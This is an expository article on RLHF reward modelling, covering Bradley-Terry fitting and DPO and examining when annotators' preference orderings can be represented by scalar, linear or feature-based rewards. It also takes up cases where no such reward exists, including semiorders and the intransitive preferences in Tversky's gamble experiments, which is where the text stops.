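# Reward-inducible annotators: when preference orders can be represented by a scalar reward, and what is lost when they cannot

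## From annotators' comparisons to a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People pick the better of two outputs. Developers fit a scoring rule to many of these choices, then train the system to produce outputs that score well. RLHF is appealing because recognising a good output is usually easier than specifying one. Most readers can choose between two poems without being able to write down the rule they used. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method on Atari games and simulated robots, and needed about an hour of human feedback to teach one of the robots a backflip. Developers later applied it to language models.

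Turning annotators' choices into scores requires an assumption about how they choose. Roughly, it is that each annotator ranks outputs as if by a hidden score, and that the same scores fit every annotator.

A *prompt* is the text a language model receives, which may be a single question or a whole conversation so far. A *response* is the text it returns. An *annotator* is a person, or a model standing in for one, who picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Each choice is a *pairwise comparison*. A *reward function* assigns a real number to each response to a prompt, and a *reward model* is a neural network that developers train to compute a reward function. They then use those numbers to train a language model, called the *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

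### How the training works

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3, is a well-documented case. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and first had them write example answers for ordinary supervised training on about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting policy whose responses were good enough to be worth comparing.

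**Collecting comparisons.** The contractors then ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, over a set of about 33,000 prompts. Developers usually break such rankings into pairs. Some interfaces allow a tie, and some ask how much better the winner is, but according to Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, almost everyone reduces the data to a chosen and a rejected response for training. Christiano and colleagues also let their annotators say that they could not compare the two. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side and left the incomparable pairs out of the data, so judgments of incomparability had no effect on the reward.

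**Fitting the reward.** The next step needs a link between rewards and choices, and the standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the annotator prefers the higher-reward response 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

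Developers choose the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, this means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))\big)\Big).$$

If the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.05 to the loss. If it scores 3 points below, the pair adds about 3.05. Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with the strongest effect on the pairs that the current scores get most wrong.

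The formula depends only on differences in reward. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that annotators' mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this too generous to their annotators, so they added a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random.

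In practice the reward model is a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes it as an embedding, which maps the prompt and response to a list of numerical features, followed by a thin "score head", which maps those features to the reward. The choice of network determines the *reward class*, the set of reward functions the model can express.

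**Training the policy.** The last step is to adjust the policy so that its responses earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

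where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting policy, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it was fitted to, and because without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. The best possible policy has a simple form:

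$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

So the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. A one-point advantage multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$, and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. In their survey of this literature, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that this step can magnify errors that looked minor when the reward was fitted.

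Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy so that the reward becomes $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels, and then fits the policy directly to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO still assumes that a hidden reward lies behind the comparisons, but that reward is now implicit in the policy's probabilities.

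The pipeline works when judged by the annotators' own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

### What it means for a reward to induce a preference

Suppose the prompt is to explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue. Response A is short and correct, B is long and correct, and C is charming but wrong. An annotator prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. These preferences form an *ordering*, which is a ranking, with ties allowed, in which every pair is compared and no preferences form a cycle.

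A reward function *induces* an ordering if it gives one response a higher number than another exactly when the ordering ranks the first response higher. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C induce this annotator's ordering, and so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0.9. Rewards of 2, 0 and 1 do not, because they put C above B. Rewards of 2, 1 and 1 do not either, because they tie B and C, which she does not regard as equal.

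Papers differ on what it means for a reward to induce a ranking "exactly". *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the preferred response get a reward at least as high as the other's. Under that definition, a reward of zero for every response induces every possible ranking, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) observes. Both papers avoid this problem by requiring the preferred response's reward to be strictly higher where it matters.

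An annotator is *reward-inducible* if some reward function in a stated class induces her preferences. This is a convenient label, not an established term. Christiano and colleagues wrote of preferences "generated by" a reward function. Ge and colleagues call a ranking "feasible" when a reward in their class induces it without ties. Other authors apply similar terms to the *pooled preference*, which gives, for each pair of responses, the share of annotators who prefer the first. Dong and colleagues ask whether it is "rationalizable" by a scalar reward, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses "reward-consistent" for much the same property.

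### The assumption in two parts

With these terms the assumption behind the pipeline comes apart into two claims:

1. Each annotator has a reward function: her preferences are reward-inducible.
2. One reward function can stand for all the annotators.

Recent theoretical papers tend to state explicitly in their set-up that individual annotators have reward functions. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) write, "Each annotator has a reward function," and then use the Bradley-Terry formula to model each annotator's choices between responses, based on her own rewards. Dong and colleagues do the same but use the term "latent utility". Halpern and colleagues sometimes assume that each annotator has an unobserved reward function that induces her preferences.

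Ge and colleagues work with rankings and don't model noise. They represent each prompt and response together as a list of features $\mathbf{x}$, and give each annotator (a "voter", in their terms) a list of weights $\theta$, so that her reward is the weighted sum $\langle \theta, \mathbf{x} \rangle$. They assume that the feature space is "rich enough" for such a reward to induce every voter's ranking. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, use the same linear rewards and also explicitly assume that any two alternatives can reasonably be compared. By 2026 this set-up had become a standard reference point, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes its voters as "linear directions over a fixed embedding".

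The noisy version is stricter than the plain ranking. An annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry formula also has a ranking, given by which response she would pick more often than not, but she must pick the higher-reward response at a rate set by the reward gap. For every pair with a gap of 1, that rate is 73%. Most of the difficulties with claim 1 already arise for the plain ranking.

Alongside their human contractors, Christiano and colleagues used a synthetic annotator, a program that always preferred whichever clip had the higher score in the underlying task. Claim 1 was true by construction for this program, but it was only a hypothesis about the contractors. Lambert thinks it is a poor hypothesis. In his lecture he lists the conditions under which classical utility theory lets a single number represent a person's preferences, and argues that essentially none of them hold in RLHF, because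 preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing and are sometimes cyclic. His verdict is sweeping, and how much it matters for training depends on how often each failure occurs.

Claim 2 is less often stated explicitly, because the notation tends to imply it. Rafailov and colleagues write that the preferences come from "some latent reward model" $r^*$, with no index for the annotator. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) use the word "presumptions" for common practices that rest on implicit premises, and they include the idea that training one model can successfully represent many users' preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe this view as treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

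The loss can't be used to check this. Suppose 60 out of 100 recorded choices favour response A over response B. That record could come from 100 annotators with the same slight preference for A, or from 60 who firmly prefer A and 40 who firmly prefer B. Considered alone, this pair gives the same loss in both cases, and the same fitted reward gap of about 0.41.

"Stand for" can also mean more than one thing. The strictest reading requires that all annotators share a single reward function and differ only by chance. A weaker reading requires only that some reward function reproduce the pooled preference, whatever the individuals are like. A still weaker one, which Ge and colleagues use, requires only that the learned reward fairly summarize people who disagree. Even the second requirement can fail when every annotator satisfies claim 1, because majority preferences can form a cycle even though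 no individual's do.

There is limited evidence for claim 2. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators who had supplied none of the training data to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original annotators had. So the learned reward did not merely capture the original annotators' quirks. But it is easy to tell a model trained to follow instructions from one that was not, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on inputs where people disagree. They also say that the procedure aligned the model to a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly. Lambert and colleagues put the agreement between people and reward models at roughly 60 to 75% across several early projects, but this figure does not distinguish disagreement due to careless annotators, conflicting annotators or a badly fitted model.

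### Where learned rewards stand in 2026

Developers now also use rewards that don't come from comparisons. For mathematics and code, they can often check an answer automatically, against a known solution or by running tests, and reward the policy for passing. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists these verifiable rewards alongside RLHF and a newer method for open-ended tasks, in which a language model grades a response against a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. Rewards learned from comparisons are still used where no answer is simply correct, as in Lambert's examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. Nasipuri and colleagues reported in October 2026 that developers who fit a reward model to human comparisons still typically use the Bradley-Terry model and still get one scalar reward from many annotators.

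Rubrics change how the reward is computed, but the result is often still a single number. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted average of the marks. Some recent systems compare responses in pairs during training. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes judges that do this for writing tasks, and others that rank responses by tournament. Rubric-based methods can also still depend on annotators. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubrics and the judge that applies them on a dataset of pairwise preferences, and counts the judge's verdict as correct when it matches the recorded choice.

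## Which orderings a reward function can represent

How much claim 1 restricts an annotator depends on the reward class. If any function from responses to numbers is allowed, every ordering of texts has a reward function that represents it. If the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features, hardly any ordering of a long list has one.

### When any function is allowed

Of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and "larger than" never forms a cycle. So any ordering that a reward function induces must compare every pair and contain no cycle. If the set is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on with none left out, a reward function can represent any ordering with these two properties.

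To see why, number the responses $y_1, y_2, y_3, \dots$ in any way at all, and let each response collect a payment for every response it beats:

$$r(y) = \sum_{k \,:\, y \succ y_k} 2^{-k}.$$

The reward $r(y)$ is a sum that includes 1/2 if $y$ beats the first response on the list, 1/4 if it beats the second, and so on. The total never exceeds 1, so the sum converges even if the list is infinite. Suppose the annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Since her preferences are transitive, $y$ beats everything that $y'$ beats. It also beats $y'$ itself, which $y'$ does not, so $y$ gets a strictly higher reward. If she judges the two equally good, they beat exactly the same responses and get the same reward. Every pair falls under one of these cases, so $r$ induces her ordering.

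In the blue-sky example, numbering the responses A, B, C gives them rewards of 3/8, 1/8 and 0. Numbering them C, B, A gives A 3/4, B 1/2 and C 0. The ordering is the same either way, but the sizes of the gaps change because they depend on the numbering and reflect nothing about the annotator.

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu gave a condition for a reward function to exist even when there are too many options to number, as with the points of a plane. There must be a countable set $Z$ of options such that, whenever $x \succ y$, $x$ is at least as good as some $z$ in $Z$, and that $z$ is at least as good as $y$. The construction above then works if we number the members of $Z$ and give an option $2^{-k}$ for beating $z_k$ and half that for tying with it. When $x \succ y$, the $z$ between them either ties with $y$, so $x$ gets the full amount for $z$ and $y$ gets half, or beats $y$, so $x$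 gets at least half and $y$ gets nothing. An ordering that violates the condition has no reward function. Debreu's better-known theorem adds continuity. On a space like the plane, if an annotator's preferences are continuous, meaning they never jump as the options change by tiny amounts, then some continuous reward function represents them.

The standard example of an ordering that violates the condition is the *lexicographic* one. Suppose options are points $(s, h)$ on the plane, and an annotator always prefers the larger $s$, however small the difference, and uses $h$ only to break ties. Her preferences are complete and transitive, but no reward function can induce them. If one did, then for each value of $s$ it would give $(s,1)$ a higher reward than $(s,0)$, leaving an interval between the two rewards. Intervals for different values of $s$ could not overlap, since every point with the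 larger $s$ beats every point with the smaller. Each interval would contain a rational number, so each value of $s$ would have a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many values of $s$ and only countably many rational numbers.

This counterexample does not apply to text, because a response is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and all such strings can be numbered by listing the shortest first. With a limit on length, the set is finite. The same goes for digital images and sound. So with an unrestricted reward class, an annotator fails to be reward-inducible only if she leaves some pair of responses unranked, her preferences are intransitive, or they depend on something other than the prompt and the response, such as which other responses are on the screen.

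A single number per response can therefore give safety absolute priority over helpfulness. Suppose safety $s$ is a whole number from 1 to 5 and helpfulness $h$ runs from 0 to 10. The reward $11s + h$ induces the ordering "safety first, then helpfulness", because one extra point of safety adds 11 and helpfulness can fall by at most 10. If helpfulness had no upper limit, an increasing function could first map it into the range between 0 and 1. Large weights stop working if there is no smallest step between safety grades, but the construction with powers of two still works as long as there are countably many responses.

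### Differences too small to notice

Ties cause a less familiar problem, which is that indifference can be intransitive even when the person judging makes no mistake. In 1956 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the example of cups of coffee with gradually rising amounts of sugar. A drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups but can taste the difference between the first and the last. Luce called this pattern a *semiorder*.

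An annotator who prefers shorter responses but only notices differences of more than ten words is not reward-inducible by the strict definition. She is indifferent between responses of 100 and 108 words, and between 108 and 116, but she prefers 100 to 116. No reward function can induce these judgements, because her indifference requires all three responses to have equal rewards, while her preference requires the 100-word response to have a higher reward than the 116-word one.

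Her case is mild, though, because a single score per response can still represent her preferences if we change how the scores are compared. Let $r$ be minus the length divided by ten, and say that she prefers $y$ to $y'$ exactly when $r(y) > r(y') + 1$. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that every semiorder on a finite set has a score with a threshold like this. If developers discard ties, as many do, the remaining comparisons all favor the shorter response, so an ordinary reward function reproduces them. If they keep ties as half-votes, the two ties pull the scores of the shortest and longest responses together while the strict preference pulls them apart, so the fitted scores can't match all three comparisons.

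### When the reward is built from features

An unrestricted class of reward functions isn't much use for training. Halpern and colleagues describe it as giving each prompt-response pair its own free score, and such scores contain no information about a response that nobody has rated. A policy constantly produces new responses, so the reward model has to score them by features they share with rated ones.

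The simplest way to score candidates is with a weighted sum of their features. Ge and colleagues model their annotators this way, giving a candidate $c$ (a prompt together with a response) with $d$ features the score $\langle\theta, \mathbf{x}_c\rangle$. In their framework, *linear social choice*, any method for combining the annotators' rankings must also output a ranking that some weight vector $\theta$ induces. They justify the linear form by noting that if one freezes all but the last layer of a reward model, the reward is a weighted sum of the features that the frozen layers output. This is a simplification, because developers often train the other layers too.

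*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the linear form by learning $K$ reward functions from everyone's comparisons and describing each annotator by $K$ weights on them. A new annotator then needs to provide very few comparisons, because the method only has to fit her weights. However, it can represent her ranking only if some mixture of the $K$ functions induces it.

A linear reward with weight vector $\theta$ ranks candidate $a$ above candidate $b$ when $\langle\theta, \mathbf{x}_a - \mathbf{x}_b\rangle$ is positive, and below when it is negative. The weight vectors for which the two tie form a hyperplane through the origin (with two features, a line). The hyperplanes for all pairs divide the space of weight vectors into regions, each corresponding to one ranking without ties, so the number of regions is the number of such rankings a linear reward can represent. Nasipuri and colleagues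 give the smallest example, which has three candidates with a single feature, at 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from highest feature value to lowest and a negative weight reverses that order, so a linear reward cannot represent the other four of the six possible rankings.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out the general count. His illustration was an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. Writing $Q(n,d)$ for the number of rankings of $n$ candidates that linear rewards on $d$ features can induce, he showed that

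$$Q(n+1,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,d-1), \qquad Q(n,1) = Q(2,d) = 2.$$

We can count the regions by adding one candidate at a time. Adding a candidate to $n$ existing ones creates $n$ new hyperplanes, one for its tie with each existing candidate. The old hyperplanes cut each new one into $Q(n,d-1)$ pieces, and each piece splits an old region in two. The new hyperplanes don't create further regions by crossing each other, because if the new candidate ties with both $a$ and $b$, then $a$ and $b$ tie with each other, so the crossing lies on an old hyperplane.

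With two features, the rankings can be counted directly by rotating the weight vector through a full circle. The ranking changes only when two candidates swap places, and each pair swaps twice per rotation. Ten candidates make 45 pairs, so a reward function can represent 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings. Cover's recurrence gives the following counts as features are added.

| Features | Rankings available for ten responses | Share of all rankings |
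|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

In general, all rankings of $n$ responses are available if and only if the number of features $d$ is at least $n-1$. Most rankings can still be available below this threshold. For example, eight features are one too few for ten responses, but they still allow four in five rankings. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore overstate the loss when they write that most rankings are unavailable whenever $d$ is below the threshold. The loss is severe when there are far fewer features than responses.

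These counts assume that the candidates' feature vectors are in "general position", which Cover defined as no three points on a line, no four in a plane, and so on. That isn't quite sufficient, because the count also fails when two differences between candidates are parallel. *Ordering points by linear functionals* gives upper and lower bounds that don't depend on such an assumption.

Parallel differences are not a technicality, since real features can easily produce them. Take four responses to the same prompt: short or long, each with or without a joke. With one feature for length and one for the joke, they sit at the corners of a square, which is a parallelogram. Suppose an annotator enjoys a joke in a short response and finds it tiresome in a long one, and ranks them:

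1. short with a joke
2. short without
3. long without
4. long with a joke

The annotator's ranking of the four responses is complete and transitive, so rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, represent it. No linear reward on the two features can, because adding the joke changes the features by the same amount in the short pair and the long pair. She prefers the joke in the short pair but not in the long pair, so the weight on jokes would have to be both positive and negative. When four responses lie at the corners of a parallelogram in feature space, a linear reward can produce only 8 of the 24 possible rankings, compared with the 12 that Cover's formula gives for four points in general position.

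### A test for any set of comparisons

The joke example is a case of a general test. Take all the comparisons an annotator has made and write down, for each, the features of the preferred response minus those of the other. Some linear reward agrees with every comparison if and only if no combination of these differences, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero. In symbols, the comparisons $a_i \succ b_i$ fail exactly when there are $\mu_i \ge 0$, not all zero, with

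$$\sum_i \mu_i\,(\mathbf{x}_{a_i} - \mathbf{x}_{b_i}) = 0.$$

One direction holds because a reward that agreed with every comparison would give each difference a positive value, and a weighted sum of positive values can't be zero. The other direction is Gordan's theorem, a classical result about linear inequalities, which Nasipuri and colleagues apply to majority preferences. In the joke example, "short with a joke minus short without" and "long without minus long with a joke" are opposite vectors, so their sum is zero.

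The test also detects cycles. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the three feature differences sum to zero whatever the features are, so changing the features cannot make these preferences representable. It does help in the joke example, where adding a third feature that equals 1 only for long responses with jokes makes all 24 rankings representable.

If a response's features are the average of three others', no linear reward can rank it above all three, because the feature differences sum to zero. Cover noted that a point inside a triangle can never come first or last under linear weights, although the number of available rankings is 12, the same as for an irregular four-sided figure. A linear reward on length therefore cannot represent an annotator who prefers a moderate length, such as 200 words over both 100 and 300. Adding the square of the length as a second feature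 makes this preference representable, because $-(\ell - 200)^2$ equals $400\ell - \ell^2$ minus a constant, and the constant does not affect comparisons.

I. J. Good and T. N. Tideman (1977) counted the maximum number of rankings possible when people rank options by closeness to an ideal point. Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues (2021), in *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$*, restate this result and add the minimum. For ten responses on a line, ideal points allow between 18 and 46 rankings, while linear rewards allow 2. In two dimensions, the maximum is 916 for ideal points and 90 for linear rewards. The choice of features therefore matters a great deal, but even a tenfold gain leaves nearly all rankings unrepresentable.

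To check a set of comparisons, Ge and colleagues use a linear program, a standard and fast kind of optimisation, to search for a weight vector that puts each preferred candidate at least 1 point above the other. The program either finds one or proves that none exists. The margin of 1 excludes the all-zero reward without changing which sets of comparisons pass, since any reward that separates the candidates can be scaled up to meet it. For a full ranking of $m$ candidates, checking the $m-1$ neighbouring pairs is enough.

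### One reward for many prompts

Annotators rarely compare more than a handful of responses to one prompt, and reward models have hundreds or thousands of features, so there are usually more than enough features to induce any ranking for a single prompt. The restriction starts to matter across prompts, because the same weight vector must be used for every prompt.

Comparisons from different prompts can cancel each other in the test above, even if each prompt's comparisons pass it separately. For example, an annotator may want a short answer to a factual question and a long bedtime story. If length is the only feature, the reward can represent either preference but not both. Adding a feature for whether the prompt asks for a story does not help if it is only a separate term in the sum, because it adds the same amount to every response to that prompt. The features have to combine prompt and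 response, as in "length, if the prompt asks for a story".

Another result of Cover's, from 1965, gives an idea of the scale. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, presents it as a question about splitting points into two classes with a hyperplane. Here the points are feature differences. With one comparison on each of $p$ prompts there are $2^p$ possible patterns of choices, and if any $d$ or fewer of the differences are linearly independent, the number that a single weight vector can reproduce is

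$$2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

A reward with 768 features can thus reproduce every pattern of choices on up to 768 prompts. On 1,536 prompts it can reproduce exactly half of the possible patterns, and on 2,000 prompts it can reproduce fewer than one in a trillion. The comparisons for InstructGPT covered about 33,000 prompts.

Real annotators may still have more than a negligible chance of fitting a linear reward, because the formula counts all conceivable patterns, including those of someone who flips a coin for every prompt, whereas people who value accuracy in one answer tend to value it in the next. The count does show that beyond a certain number of prompts, the fit depends on whether the features capture what people care about.

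Nasipuri and colleagues tested whether one linear reward function could represent the majority preferences of many groups. They used rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements written by a language model on a discussion topic. Each trial combined 500 questions, or 2,000 statements, which a standard text encoder turned into lists of 768 features. After dropping some comparisons to break any cycles, they looked for one weight vector that would agree with the majority preferences within each group. Their best method got only 1.4% of these comparisons wrong. They measured this on the comparisons used for fitting, so it does not show that the same weights would work for new questions. The result also applies to majorities, not individual annotators. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit with the same features got 17.5% wrong, so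 standard training can miss a good reward even when the reward class contains one.

### Different meanings of "rich"

Papers in this area often assume that something is "rich" or "rich enough", and the word covers several conditions that can hold separately.

Here, a reward class is rich if it can induce every ordering in question. A linear class with at least $n-1$ features in general position is rich for $n$ responses, and Cover's table shows how quickly richness fails with fewer features. Ge and colleagues' assumption that the feature space is "rich enough" is weaker, because it only requires the class to contain a reward for each annotator who took part. Two features may be enough if those annotators all value the same two things.

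Even when every annotator has a linear reward, there may not be one that represents what they jointly prefer. Ge and colleagues construct an example with three such annotators and seven responses, one of which has features in the middle of the others. Each annotator ranks this middle response second, after a different favourite, so at least two of the three prefer it to any given alternative. The majority preferences form a valid ranking with the middle response first, but no linear reward can rank it first.

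A population, as opposed to a reward class, is rich if it may contain any inducible ordering. Proofs that a method fails tend to rely on a rich population, because they involve constructing annotators whose disagreements make the method fail. The class and the population can differ in richness. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, the annotators' rewards are linear, but the learned reward may be a polynomial or a small neural network. The reward class is then far richer than it must be to represent the annotators' orderings, yet fitted rewards can still contradict a unanimous preference.

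Dong and colleagues use "richer" differently, to mean features that distinguish more responses. In their set-up the score head can be any function of the features, so the only restriction is that responses with identical features must get identical rewards. One feature is then enough to induce every ordering of a finite set, if it takes a different value for each response. For the three candidates at 0, 1 and 2, linear rewards allow two rankings, while an unrestricted score head allows all six. Distinguishing responses is therefore different from being able to rank them freely, and the score head determines which of the two is the bottleneck.

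It is hard to establish that annotators satisfy any such assumption. Nasipuri and colleagues object that Ge and colleagues' version is "not testable without eliciting complete rankings", which hardly anyone collects. They are right that confirming the assumption requires complete rankings, but refuting it can take much less. Two comparisons were enough in the joke example. Such a refutation doesn't show whether the annotator has no reward function or the developer is missing a feature.

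### What the Bradley-Terry model adds

The conditions so far only require an annotator to have a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model also requires her choice rates to match the reward gaps, an assumption that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls "Bradley-Terry regularity".

It is easiest to see what this requires in terms of odds. If an annotator picks A over B with probability $p_{AB}$, the odds are $p_{AB}/(1-p_{AB})$, and under the Bradley-Terry model the logarithm of the odds equals the reward gap. Gaps add up, since the gap from A to C is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. So log-odds must add up too:

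$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}.$$

Suppose the annotator picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. These two probabilities determine how often she picks A over C. The odds are 1.5 in both cases, so the odds of A over C must be $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, or a probability of 69%.

Now suppose she picks A over C 55% of the time. She still has an ordering, because she picks A over B, B over C and A over C more often than not. But no set of rewards fits her choices under the Bradley-Terry model. Replacing the logistic function with another increasing curve wouldn't help. The reward gap from A to C is larger than the gap from A to B or from B to C, so any such curve would put the probability of picking A over C above 0.6. She need not be careless to choose this way. A and B might be nearly identical apart from one visible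 flaw, as might B and C, while A and C differ in so many ways that they are hard to compare.

If developers fit the model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, the best fit predicts about 0.55 for A over B, 0.55 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C. These predictions preserve her ordering but make A and C the easiest pair to compare, when she finds it the hardest.

Additivity is also sufficient, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1. Any response can serve as the reference, with each response's reward defined as its log-odds against that reference. If log-odds add up for every three responses, the difference between two rewards equals the log-odds between those two responses, as the model requires. Dong and colleagues use an equivalent condition, that the log-odds from A to B, B to C and C back to A must sum to zero. For the annotator above, they sum to about 0.61.

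Bradley-Terry rewards also cannot exactly match a perfectly consistent annotator, but for a different reason. If she always picks A over B, the odds are infinite, and no finite reward gap produces them. Her preferences are the easiest to order, yet the rewards can only approach her behaviour as the gap grows without limit. Ge and colleagues note that the loss may then have no minimum, so they study the rankings that rewards induce as the loss approaches its infimum.

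The "safety first" reward, $11s + h$, gives safety absolute priority in its ordering, but not in the choices it predicts under the Bradley-Terry formula. If one response is a point less safe than another, the formula predicts that an annotator will choose it about once in 60,000 times when the two are equally helpful, but 27% of the time when it is 10 points more helpful. Changing the weight on safety from 11 to 15 reduces the 27% to under 1% without changing the ordering.

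Some restrictions on the reward class limit these probabilities without ruling out any ranking. Procaccia and colleagues assume that each annotator's reward is Lipschitz continuous, so the rewards of two responses can differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. For a finite set of distinct responses, this rules out no ordering, because any reward function can be scaled down to satisfy the limit without changing its ordering. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the assumption implies that an annotator chooses almost at random between responses that are close together. An annotator who reliably spots a single wrong digit in two otherwise identical answers would violate it, unless the distance measure treats that digit as a large difference.

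## Intransitive preferences in a single annotator

An annotator whose preferences form a cycle is not reward-inducible, whatever features the reward model uses. Even a careful, clear-headed annotator can have cyclic preferences. Suppose she scores three responses from 1 to 3 on each of accuracy, clarity and tone.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
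| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

She prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone. She gives the same three answers every time, so collecting more comparisons does not remove the cycle. If she added up the marks instead, all three responses would tie at 6. Her rule produces a cycle because it counts the criteria each response wins and ignores the margins. A majority vote among three people can form a cycle in the same way.

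In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May looked for this pattern by asking 62 college students to choose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, which is the cycle that the two-out-of-three rule predicts, and no student showed the opposite cycle.

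That is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems. Overall, 39 students preferred the first partner to the second, 57 preferred the second to the third, and 33 preferred the third to the first. If every student had answered the three questions independently at those rates, about 19 would have formed May's cycle and about one the opposite cycle. Each student answered each question only once, so the data can't show whether the students followed a rule or wavered.

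### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked the same people the same questions many times. He started from a rule that combines the lexicographic ordering and the semiorder from the previous section. Under this rule, an employer picks the more intelligent of two applicants, unless their scores are too close to trust, in which case she picks the more experienced one. If each applicant in a row is slightly more intelligent and clearly less experienced than the one before, she prefers the earlier applicant in each neighbouring pair. But she prefers the last applicant to the first, because the difference in their intelligence scores is large enough to trust.

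Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, *a* to *e*. From *a* to *e*, the prize fell from \$5.00 to \$4.00 while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in chance hard to judge. He expected some people to choose by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and by the chance when comparing *a* with *e*. He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates for this tendency and kept eight. They chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering earlier answers.

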